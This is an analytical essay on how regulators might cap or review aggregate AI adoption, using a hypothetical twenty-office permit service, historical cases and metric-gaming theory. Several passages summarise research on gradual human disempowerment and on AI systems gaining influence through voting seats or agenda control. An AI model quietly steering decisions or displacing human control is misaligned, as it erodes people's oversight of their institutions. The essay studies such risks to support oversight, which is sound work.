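# Choosing which quantity to cap or review when AI is adopted step by step

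## Why a total is decided directly, and what has to be chosen

An aggregate limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about a total or share that many separate decisions produce, such as the percentage of insurance claims that AI systems settle or the number of government offices that run on one company's model. Most rules about AI concern one use at a time. Regulators have reason to care about aggregates because institutions rarely adopt AI all at once. One department buys a transcription tool, another lets a model sort its post and stops replacing the clerks who used to do it, and after some years the whole institution works differently, although nobody in it decided that it should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steps like these could end in a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. The problem also arises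 in much less extreme cases, wherever a total matters and nobody is responsible for it.

### The railway at Ithaca

The classic account of the difficulty comes from economics. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, reliably in all weather and seasons. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. Fares did not cover the cost of the service, and the railway shut the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*). Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the case in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) to argue more generally that everyone involved can act sensibly and still produce a result that nobody wanted.

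A traveller with a car was right to drive in clear weather, and one trip more or less made no difference to the line's survival. The railway, going by its accounts, was right to stop a service that lost money. But the railway had to decide whether to keep the line or close it, and it judged what people wanted by ticket sales, which reflected only travellers' decisions about how to make their next journey. Travellers also valued knowing that a train would be there in a snowstorm, and they had no way to buy that. Kahn suggested asking each resident how much he or she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service available, but nobody asked them. If the pledges came to more than the residents actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a failure of the market.

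Suppose a hundred consumers each choose option x, and their choices together cause the market to make a large decision X, where X equals 100x. In Kahn's words, as Futility Closet reprints them, it is "not necessarily true that those same consumers would have voted for that ..." if someone had asked them to decide X as a single question. They might have voted differently because each of them compared x with the alternative, y, on the assumption that y would still be available next time. For example, each might prefer driving to taking the train today, assuming the train will still run tomorrow. Their combined choices end the train service, which none of them considered when deciding to drive.

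The hundred might still have voted for X, and some railways should close. The argument shows only that people's separate choices don't settle the matter, so somebody has to ask them.

Waiting makes it harder to ask about the total, because small choices also change the options people have later. Kahn pointed out that as a railway loses passengers, it has more trouble attracting capital and competent managers, its service gets worse, and driving becomes the sensible choice for still more people. By the tenth year, someone choosing between car and train faces a train service that nine years of earlier choices have made worse.

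The pattern also occurs without ticket sales. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) applied it to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half their marshland between 1950 and 1970 as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. No one planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen preservation if anyone had asked. He thought no higher authority stepped in because large agencies get caught in their own procedures and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and because politicians find it much easier to rule on one tract of land than on a coastline.

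### Twenty offices and one tool

Imagine a public service that issues permits from twenty offices of equal size. A supplier offers an AI tool that reads applications and drafts the decisions. Each office manager tries it, finds it faster than the clerks and at least as accurate, and signs a contract. Each manager also asks what would happen if the tool failed for a month, and concludes that the other offices, where staff still process applications by hand, would take over the work.

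For the first office the answer is sound. Its work, spread over nineteen others, gives each of them about 5 per cent more to do. Once five offices have the tool, a failure that hits all five together leaves the other fifteen with a third more work. With ten offices on the tool, the workload of the remaining ten doubles. With fifteen, it quadruples for the last five, and with twenty, no office is left that works by hand. No manager reasoned worse than the one before, but the fallback that the first could rely on no longer existed for the last, because the other offices had made the same choice and nobody's file recorded how many had. The Ithaca decline also sets in, as clerks who have not processed an application unaided for three years are slow at it and new ones never learn.

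Under stricter approval, a reviewer at headquarters might examine every contract before the manager signs. If the reviewer looks at the tool's accuracy, its cost and its effect on that office, twenty good applications will pass, because the danger comes from many offices depending on the same tool. A reviewer who instead asks how many offices already depend on the tool will catch the danger, but must know at what number to refuse, and is then deciding the total rather than approving individual adoptions.

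The United States federal government is a large-scale example. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how civilian agencies use AI. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), each agency's chief AI officer must set up a process for identifying "high-impact" uses, arrange an independent review before anyone accepts the risks of such a use, and track these uses centrally. These duties apply to one use case at a time, while the number of uses grows. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the government's latest inventory had 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. Of these, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and another 25 named Anthropic's model Claude. When Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration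 ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. That order applied to all the Claude uses at once, however well each had done in its own agency's review.

Ireland's environmental law went wrong in the same way. European law required member states to assess certain projects before approving them if they were likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland chose which projects to assess by size, with thresholds of 70 hectares for new forest, 100 for land reclamation and 50 for peat extraction. A survey of the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in County Clare, then found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, a little over four hectares each on average. None of them had undergone an impact assessment. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion, because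 a rule that ignores the cumulative effect of projects can let every project of a given type escape assessment even when together they do significant damage.

### Caps and review triggers

Deciding a total directly means setting a level for the aggregate in advance, while the small decisions continue. The board of the permit service could rule that at most twelve of the twenty offices may depend on the tool. This is a cap, a level that the aggregate may not exceed. The board would then refuse a thirteenth office, however strong its case. Or the board could rule that when the tenth office applies, adoption stops until the board has voted in public on whether to continue. This is a review trigger, a level at which a named body must decide openly whether the aggregate may keep rising. Ireland's thresholds worked like triggers, since a plantation of more than 70 hectares led to an assessment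 rather than a ban.

A cap fixes the answer in advance, while a trigger only guarantees that someone will consider the question. Kahn's argument alone supports a trigger, because it shows only that the small choices leave the question open. A cap needs a further justification, such as a harm that would be very hard to undo once the total had passed a certain point. A cap also has a drawback that the permit service would soon notice, since the thirteenth office may be the one the tool would have helped most, and it would miss out because it applied late. A trigger's weakness, which Odum saw in environmental agencies, is that a body that finds the large decision awkward can let it be settled by default. This is why the definition requires a named body and an open decision.

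### A quantity, its unit and its boundary

Neither instrument works until someone specifies what to count. All twenty managers could endorse "The service should not depend too heavily on AI" on the day they signed, but a rule needs a quantity, and "offices that depend on the tool" only partly defines one. An office might count as dependent because it holds a licence or because it could not get through a week without the tool, and those criteria produce different lists. The unit also matters. If one office handled 40 per cent of all applications, counting offices would give it the same weight as the smallest office, whereas counting applications would reflect its larger share. The rule also needs a boundary that determines whether the total includes a contractor who handles the overflow, or a rival tool built on the same underlying model.

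Such choices alone can change a figure considerably, as reports on the federal inventory show. Government Executive reported growth of 105 per cent over 2024. For the same inventory, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported nearly 70 per cent, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported 69 per cent. Brookings covered 41 agencies and Government Executive 56, but most of the difference in growth comes from the starting point. Government Executive measured from 1,757 use cases in 2024, while Brookings' published percentages imply about 2,130.

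NASA listed 18 AI use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed in any major way. The reporting requirements had changed, and NASA now included research and development. Without NASA's increase, the government's total would have been about 3,200. A review trigger set at 3,500 use cases would therefore have been met in 2025 because of a change in one agency's reporting.

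The unit being counted is no better defined. A "use case" in the inventory can be a plan, a pilot, a working system or one that the agency has already retired. Among entries that gave a stage of deployment, Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent had not got beyond a pilot. The inventory also counts ordinary commercial products only in part. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every use of off-the-shelf AI, and lets agencies report such uses in consolidated form. Yet more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, according to an OMB deputy director cited in FedScoop. Defence and intelligence are excluded altogether. The inventory can still serve its purpose of informing the public despite these gaps, but a limit based on its headline number would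 often respond to changes in paperwork rather than in the use of AI.

A boundary can fail even when its drafters anticipated the problem. Ireland's forestry rule counted an applicant's new forest together with any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, which stopped one developer from splitting a project. But it didn't cover several developers planting side by side, each below 70 hectares, and the CJEU singled out this gap. The parties also disputed the size of the whole. Ireland called the cleared land in the Burren insignificant, at less than 1 per cent of the area's 30,000 hectares. But 31 of the 59 sites lay inside proposed heritage areas, and the clearances looked much larger when measured against those.

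### Three tests and five candidates

A quantity must pass three tests to be suitable for a cap or a trigger. It must be measurable, so that the regulator can get the figure at a bearable cost without simply trusting the people the limit binds. It must be hard to game, meaning that people can't easily change the reported figure without changing what it was meant to measure. And it must track the harm, rising and falling with it even after people have begun to respond to the limit. Ireland's thresholds also failed this third test. Hectares are easy to measure, but a small plantation on living blanket bog destroys the bog, and the CJEU faulted Ireland for looking at size alone.

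For AI, the five most obvious candidates are the share of decisions delegated to AI, the human capacity to check what AI systems do, dependence on a single provider, the number of jobs displaced, and limits on the models themselves, such as a ceiling on their capabilities. A decision is delegated if an AI system settles its outcome in practice, whoever signs it.

These quantities can differ widely for the same events. In the permit service, dependence on one provider reaches its maximum when the twentieth office signs. The delegated share could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on whether the clerks still evaluate the drafts or only sign them. Capacity to check might look ample for a year or two, while experienced clerks remain, and then fall. Job losses could stay at zero for as long as managers find their staff other work. A limit on the models would not capture the change,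 because the model is the same one the first office bought.

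## Stating the harm and defining the quantity

Which of these figures the permit service should watch depends on what its board fears. A board that fears a month without service and one that fears careless refusals could both vote to limit "AI use", but they would need to count different things. The work therefore starts with a description, without numbers, of who would lose what and the steps by which the spread of AI would cause that loss. Someone can then look for a step to count. It is rarely the last step, the harm itself, because the harm tends to arrive late or in a form that nobody records. The regulator then has to use a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the harm.

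A proxy is only as reliable as the steps linking it to the harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how AI might lead to catastrophe and require a separate argument for each step, because evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. The same rule applies in less extreme cases. If AI drafts 80 per cent of a permit office's decisions, it doesn't follow that the clerks have stopped reading the drafts.

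### Errors, outages and wages

An error goes uncaught when the AI system gets a case wrong, the person checking it doesn't notice, and the decision stands. If a service handles N cases a year, the system gets a share e of them wrong, and checkers catch a share c of those errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors get through each year. With 10,000 cases, an error rate of 2 per cent and a catch rate of 30 per cent, 140 errors get through. If the supplier then halves the error rate, and the checkers, who now seldom find anything, catch only 10 per cent of errors, the number falls to 90. The harm has shrunk even though the checking has got much worse. If the service then puts five times as many cases through the system, the number rises to 450.

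The factor c is the hardest of the three to find, because nobody has a list of the errors that got through. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests sending checkers cases they should flag and counting how many they miss. A reader replied that such tests favour failures that are easy to stage. The tests also miss organisations whose staff spot an error but do nothing about it, for instance because they worry about liability.

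When many systems fail at once, the harm comes more from the timing of the failures than from their number. Suppose ten offices each use a tool that is down on 1 per cent of days. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all ten are down on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. If all ten run on the same model and fail only when it fails, the chance is 1 per cent. Average downtime is the same in both cases. The quantity to measure is therefore how much of the work would stop if one model or provider stopped. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, whose resilience has rested on having many parts that fail for unrelated reasons. Back-ups need the same scrutiny because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, extra layers of protection help only if they do not share a weakness, and the number of layers is no evidence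 of that.

When AI takes over some tasks and an employer needs fewer hours of work, people can lose income and bargaining power in two ways. Some lose their jobs or never get hired, so the quantities to count are hours and hires. Others keep their jobs but bargain from a weaker position because the employer could now manage without them. Their pay may fall even if no jobs are cut, so a count of redundancies would miss them. A better measure is pay itself, or the share of an organisation's income that goes to wages.

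### Gradual disempowerment

Loss of human influence over institutions has the longest causal chain, and Kulveit and colleagues have set it out in most detail. They observe that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to run. People control these institutions explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the institutions need them. A government that depends on workers' taxes and on people to staff its offices and army has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need shrinks and the explicit controls weaken with it, even if no AI system ever seizes power. Economic power also shapes culture and politics, which in turn alter how the economy behaves.

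Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for tracking the process in each domain. For the economy, they would measure the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision, in addition to labour's share of national income. For culture, they propose measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, AI's role in legal processes and policy-making, and whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

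These metrics measure different points on the chain. The fraction of corporate decisions is near the start, where it can be counted but the harm is still several steps away. Whether voters can still change what a government does is very nearly the harm itself, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the steps in between: authority passes to AI, people's meaningful influence erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone doesn't complete this chain, because people may keep the right to overrule the system, an alternative to it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

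In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose something to count in that middle stretch. They say no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they build theirs on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. On a five-person panel that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems that vote replace two of the five people, only one of the ten coalitions is still entirely human. AI then holds 40 per cent of the seats and is part of nine of the ten coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how such coalitions are distributed,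 how small they are and who is in them. The end point of their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

But an AI system can have influence without voting. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route, because people never learn of the options the system left out. He suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

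### Objections to the gradual picture

Some critics doubt that handing decisions to AI is a loss at all. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want, might decide better and even increase their effective control. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be the grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real AI use, likewise holds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself disempowering or harmful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics cannot separate uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, a world in which AI writes all the code might leave people stronger or weaker.

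The essay's argument depends on the systems being aligned, which a permit board cannot establish from its own files. The objection still changes what the board should count. A handoff is evidence of lost influence only to the extent that people could no longer take the decision back. A service that delegates half its decisions but could quickly resume making them has given up less influence than one that delegates a fifth and has no staff left who know how to make them. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

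Another objection is that the chain will run less smoothly than Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits them with bringing the economy, culture and politics into the analysis of AI risk, but finds only reinforcing feedback in their account, in which each loss makes the next more likely. People also resist. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already struck over AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States are taking up AI at different speeds and under different rules. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch, reverse or break off suddenly.

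This forecast is more believable than a steady slide, but it gives a regulator little reassurance. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. His critique does undermine the habit of fitting a line to past adoption to predict the year it will reach a limit. It also counts against using global averages. If AI settles 10 per cent of some class of decisions in one country and 70 per cent in another of the same size, the average of 40 describes neither, and only one of them may need a limit. A regulator who takes the critique seriously would also record what slows or reverses adoption, such as how many offices have stopped using a tool and how often appeals overturn its decisions.

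Jedlička raises the further difficulty that an index can help bring about what it describes, which economists call performativity. If a published figure showed that most agencies delegate half their decisions, the public might become alarmed and resist, but the remaining agencies might just as easily conclude that half is normal.

### Numerator, denominator and stakes

Suppose the board now wants the share of decisions that AI makes. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on what counts as one decision. Say the service buys new software and receives 1,000 bids. An AI system cuts them to five, and a manager reads the five and picks a winner. AI has made 995 of 1,000 decisions if the unit is a bid accepted or rejected, but none out of one if the unit is a contract awarded. Which unit to use depends on the harm. Someone worried about unfair treatment of bidders should count bids, which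 also reveals some of Boudreaux's agenda control.

AI's share of decisions can rise because the total grows, even if people decide as much as before. Suppose people decide all 10,000 of the service's applications, and the service then adds an automatic yearly check of 10,000 existing permits that nobody had checked before. AI's share of decisions goes from zero to 50 per cent, though people still decide all 10,000 applications. A board that fears lost influence may learn more from the number of decisions people still make.

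The quantity to limit can be a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of offices that depend on the tool today. A flow is an amount per period, such as the number of offices that adopted it this year. If five offices adopt the tool in the first year, four in the second, three in the third and two in the fourth, the flow falls every year while the stock climbs from 5 to 14. Dependence is a stock, so a regulator who limited yearly adoptions could conclude from the falling number that the danger was easing. Errors arrive as a flow but can accumulate into a stock. If 200 permits are wrongly granted each year and each lasts ten years, 2,000 wrong permits will eventually be in force at once.

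The boundary caused much of the trouble in the federal inventory and in Ireland, and differences in stakes can cause as much. Suppose 500 of the service's 10,000 applications are high-stakes, such as requests to store chemicals near housing. A clerk can settle a routine application at the counter in minutes, but high-stakes applications come with long engineering reports, so staff use the tool on those, where it saves the most time.

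| Applications | Total | Decided by AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Routine | 9,500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

A 10 per cent cap on the share of all applications that AI decides would not restrict this service. It would stop a neighbouring service where AI decides 2,000 routine cases and no high-stakes ones, although most people would find that service less worrying.

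One remedy is to weight the cases. If a high-stakes application counts as 20 routine ones, AI's share is (300 × 20 + 200) ÷ (500 × 20 + 9,500), or about 32 per cent. The share is 14 per cent with a weight of 5 and 51 per cent with a weight of 100. The figure depends mostly on a weight that somebody had to make up, and few readers of the annual report will know the weight. Separate limits for high-stakes and routine cases remove the need for one. They still require a judgement about which cases are high-stakes, but people can inspect and dispute that judgement case by case.

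A complete definition might be the share of all decided applications whose outcome the tool determined in practice, measured each quarter across the twenty offices and their contractors, with high-stakes cases reported separately.

### Counting use or counting condition

All of that still describes how much AI the service uses. Managers of American wilderness areas faced a similar choice when visitor numbers grew by more than 4 per cent a year, and for a long time they asked how many visitors an area could take. In *The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning*, a US Forest Service manual, Stankey, Cole and colleagues (1985) asked instead what conditions are acceptable. Visitor numbers predict damage poorly, since even light use can wear away plants and soil, and the damage depends heavily on where people camp and how they behave.

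Under the method, managers first describe the kinds of place they want to keep, from pristine valleys to busy lakesides. They choose indicators, survey the present state, and set a standard for each kind of place before deciding what to do, and they keep measuring afterwards. For solitude, Stankey and colleagues prefer to count the other parties a hiker meets rather than the more obvious visitor-days per thousand acres, because encounters spoil solitude and density is only weakly linked to them. One of their sample standards allows no more than two encounters a day on at least 90 per cent of summer days. Another allows no other party camped within sight or sound in a pristine area, and up to four in the busiest. In *Historical development of limits of acceptable change* (1997), Cole and Stankey call such standards, which define the least that is acceptable, the most critical element of the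 process.

A permit service could write one in the same form: on at least 90 per cent of unannounced test days, an office can process a normal day's applications without the tool. This describes a condition that is much closer to the fear of a month without service than any count of licences. The manual also rules out some conditions by requiring that a good indicator be affordable to measure, relate to the amount or type of use, reflect what users care about, and respond to what managers do. Average local wages would be a poor indicator for the permit board because they move with the whole economy and the board can hardly influence them.

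The method includes limits on visitor numbers, but only at a late stage. Stankey and colleagues argue that while conditions are well within the standard, nobody understands the relation between use and damage well enough to say how much more use an area could bear. A capacity figure would be close to meaningless, and might create "a false sense of security" as long as use stayed below it. Once conditions approach the standard, present use is a fair estimate of capacity. If conditions are far past the standard, with hikers meeting twice as many parties as it allows, managers might halve the number of visitors, see what happens and adjust.

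Trial and error of this kind works when the damage can be undone. Stankey and colleagues concede that pristine conditions, once lost, do not return in any reasonable time, and the same may be true of an office's skills once its last experienced clerk has retired. Where recovery is slow, the standard has to be based on a condition that deteriorates early, such as the clerks' speed on a test day, and the board has to act before the clerks fail the test. It is still worth counting the offices that rely on the tool, because that number will rise well before anyone's skills fade.

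## Testing a quantity for measurement, gaming and fit to the harm

The permit board has now written down two quantities: how many offices could not work without the tool, and what share of applications the tool settles in practice. It can test both before setting a limit on either, and the tests would take a few weeks of staff time.

### Two counters and a calendar

To test the share of applications decided by the tool, the board could give two people the written definition and the same 200 decided files, and ask each to mark the files that the tool decided, without conferring. Suppose one marks 90 files and the other 84, with only 60 files on both lists. Their totals are close, at 45 and 42 per cent, but they disagree about 54 files, more than a quarter of the sample. They agree on 73 per cent of the files, compared with about 51 per cent if they had marked files at random at the same rates.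 The definition is too loose, and the totals were close by luck. Perhaps one counter treated a draft as decisive whenever the clerk changed nothing, and the other only when the clerk had spent less than a minute on it. The board has to decide which test applies, rewrite the definition and repeat the count.

It also matters whose files the counters use. An office's own return comes from the manager bound by the limit, who has an interest in a low figure. The supplier's logs are more detailed, but a supplier that wants to sell more licences has the same interest. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence, and the board needs to draw its own random sample.

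Delay can make an accurate figure useless. Suppose one office a month adopts the tool and the board has set a review trigger at ten offices. The board counts offices every quarter and publishes the result two months later. If the tenth office signs the day after a count, the board learns of it five months later, when fifteen offices have the tool. Requiring managers to notify the board before they sign removes the delay and takes only a form. Counting decided applications takes more work. If two people each spend a quarter of an hour on every file, a count of 200 files takes 100 hours, and quarterly counts take nearly a quarter of one clerk's working year.

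### Pricing the cheapest way round

The people who will have to work under a limit know best how to get round it. The board can ask a few managers to list every way they could lower the figure without changing how they work, and promise not to hold the answers against them. For the share of applications decided by AI, the list might include signing AI drafts without reading them, sending cases to a contractor whose decisions aren't counted, adding trivial decisions to the denominator, and switching the tool off during the count.

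Each way of getting under a cap takes some effort, and the easiest deserves the most attention because people will probably use it. Suppose an office receives ten applications a week, the tool settles five and the cap allows three. To comply, clerks must process two more by hand every week, at 40 minutes each, or about 17 hours a quarter. If the count always covers the same known week of the quarter, they can pass by processing two more by hand in that week alone, which takes 80 minutes.

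An office gains by gaming when g + pF < c, where g is the hours of work gaming takes, p the chance of getting caught, F the penalty converted to hours of work, and c the hours complying takes. With a one in twenty chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be worth more than 320 hours of work to deter this office, and few services would impose that. Counting in random, unannounced weeks is simpler, because the office would then have to comply all the time to be sure of a good figure. The board must then estimate g for the next easiest way of gaming on the list, since some managers will move on to it.

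### Does the figure move with the harm?

A board worried that clerks will lose their skills can compare each office's share of AI-decided applications with the number of applications its clerks process on an unannounced day without the tool. If offices with high shares do no worse, either the share is a poor proxy for lost skill or the loss has not happened yet.

The figure must also come early enough for the board to act. Suppose skills fade noticeably three years after an office adopts the tool. If the figures arrive after five months, the board takes six months to decide and retraining takes eighteen, the response uses 29 of the 36 months available. If skills fade after two years instead, the response will be too late, even if the figure tracks the harm closely.

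It is harder to tell whether the link between the share and the loss of skill will hold under a cap, because all the evidence so far comes from offices that had no reason to care about the figure. The board could cap the share in five offices first and give the same tests to clerks in all twenty. If the share falls in the capped offices but their clerks' skills decline as fast as everyone else's, the share no longer tracks the harm. A short pilot will miss methods of evasion that take time to develop.

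### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists met this problem when central banks tried to control inflation by controlling money. In the early 1970s many central banks set a target for the growth of a monetary total, such as cash plus bank deposits. Each tended to choose the total that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the totals they had targeted. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. People usually quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure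 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart adds that authorities want to show they have met their own targets, so they may tolerate manipulation they notice. The permit board should not leave the counting to officials who take credit for a low figure.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's remark because the work itself can get worse as well as the statistics. Campbell's examples included police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. In a permit office, a rule that clerks must overrule the tool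 in at least 5 per cent of cases, as proof of independent judgement, could lead them to reject sound drafts towards the end of each month to meet the quota.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. In the simplest, which they call regressional, the measure is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors. Suppose headquarters plants mistakes in drafts, counts how many each office catches, and lets the best offices use the tool more. If luck and real skill vary equally between offices, and both follow a bell curve, an office that scores 20 points above the average is on average only 10 points better, which the board can correct for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared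 with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. Hours of checking that offices log themselves might behave like this, if the highest totals come from clerks who left the timer running overnight.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. If five of the twenty permit offices depend on the tool and it fails, the other fifteen each have a third more work. If fifteen depend on it, the other five each have four times their normal work, whereas a straight-line projection from the first case would give only twice.

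The causal variant arises from the regulator's own intervention. Careful clerks spend longer on each draft, so reading time is a fair sign of care until the board programs the software to keep every draft open for five minutes before anyone can sign. Recorded reading time then goes up without any increase in care, because clerks do other things while they wait.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a story from colonial India, which they treat as possibly legendary, that the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a service paid clerks a bonus for every AI error they reported, the clerks might feed the tool illegible scans to cause errors.

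### A model of leakage

People often respond to a limit by doing less of what it covers and more of something similar that it leaves out. A simple model shows when this matters:

H = aQ + bS

H is the harm, Q the quantity under the limit, and S the substitute. The numbers a and b give the harm that one unit of each causes. If a limit reduces Q by ΔQ and people respond by increasing S by ΔS, leakage is the harm added through S divided by the harm removed through Q:

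L = (b × ΔS) ÷ (a × ΔQ)

At L = 0 the limit works in full, at L = 1 it achieves nothing, and above 1 it makes matters worse.

Suppose the permit tool settles 6,000 applications a year and lets through 4 more errors per 1,000 than clerks working by hand. The board caps the tool at 4,000 applications. Clerks process 1,500 of the other 2,000 by hand but, because they are short of time, put the remaining 500 through chatbots on their own phones. Nobody has tested these chatbots on permit law, and they let through 10 extra errors per 1,000. The cap removes 8 errors through Q and adds 5 through S, so leakage is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 per cent. The annual report will show that use of the tool fell by a third, while extra errors fell by only an eighth, from 24 to 21.

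Leakage here is the share of displaced work that moved to the chatbots, a quarter, multiplied by their relative harm per case, two and a half. If 40 per cent of the work had moved, the cap would not have reduced total harm. If clerks had moved all 2,000 cases to a simple checklist program that let through one extra error per 1,000 cases, leakage would have been 25 per cent. A board can therefore improve a cap by offering people a safer substitute before they find their own.

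In the model, each unit does the same harm however many there are. That is reasonable for uncaught errors but wrong for outages, where each additional office that depends on the tool adds more harm than the one before. Usually nobody records the quantity S, although researchers can measure leakage by experiment for some limits, such as a limit on pretraining loss (a score for how badly a model predicts text before its later training).

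### The corset

Britain's attempt to restrain its money supply in the 1970s shows how officials chose a total to watch, and how bankers and their customers responded. In 1971 the authorities dropped ceilings on bank lending and intended to rely more on interest rates. According to the Bank of England's review *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), lending to the private sector then grew by 33 per cent in 1973 alone. How much this alarmed people depended on which measure of the money supply they watched. M3, a broad measure that included large interest-bearing deposits, grew by 28 per cent that year, while M1, a narrower one, grew by little more than 5 per cent. Some of the growth in M3 was artificial. Overdraft rates lagged behind the rates banks paid on large deposits, so at times a company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money at another and keep the difference. This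 raised M3 even though the company had spent nothing.

In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalls arguing in early 1971 that the reform would make M3 misleading and that the Bank should concentrate on M1. He acknowledged that M3 was the established official index, that M3 could be related to another official measure of credit while M1 could not, and that adequate monthly figures for M1 did not yet exist. The Bank did not shift its emphasis to M1. Over the next few years, M1 stayed close to what earlier research had predicted, but M3 did not. This suggests he was right about M3, though M1 may have stayed predictable partly because nobody was targeting it.

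In November 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates, and the Bank asked Goodhart for a method. He compared four: a ceiling on lending, a charge on additional lending, a maximum interest rate on deposits, and a charge on additional interest-bearing deposits. He thought the ceiling was the worst, and he expected exemptions for priority borrowers to weaken any control on lending before long. He preferred the charge on deposits. The Bank could calculate total interest-bearing deposits from statistics it already had, whereas attempts to isolate large "wholesale" deposits had proved too complicated. Banks could also choose whether to bid for interest-bearing deposits, but they could not refuse money that customers left in accounts without interest.

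The scheme, known as the corset, began in December 1973. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to deposit part of the excess at the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. Under the scale in force from November 1974, a bank with an allowance of £100 million that held £106 million had to deposit 5 per cent of the first £3 million of excess, 25 per cent of the next £2 million and 50 per cent of the last £1 million, or £1.15 million in all. The authorities used the corset three times, the last from June 1978 to June 1980.

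Lending soon moved outside the cap. A company that wanted to borrow would issue a bill, a written promise to pay on a given date. Its bank guaranteed the bill, and an investor outside the banking system lent the money by buying it. The investor then held something about as safe and easy to sell as a bank's certificate of deposit, but the transaction added nothing to the bank's deposits. Such bills rose from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980.

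There were other ways around the corset. Small banks were exempt, and in the third period they grew disproportionately. Some banks may have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere over the monthly reporting day. Banks that expected the corset to return also built up deposits beforehand, to start from a higher base. In February 1978 a Treasury minister warned Parliament that a revived scheme might use a base from before its announcement (Hansard, 1978), and when the authorities revived it in June, they used such a base. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, companies could deposit and borrow sterling abroad, where the corset did not apply.

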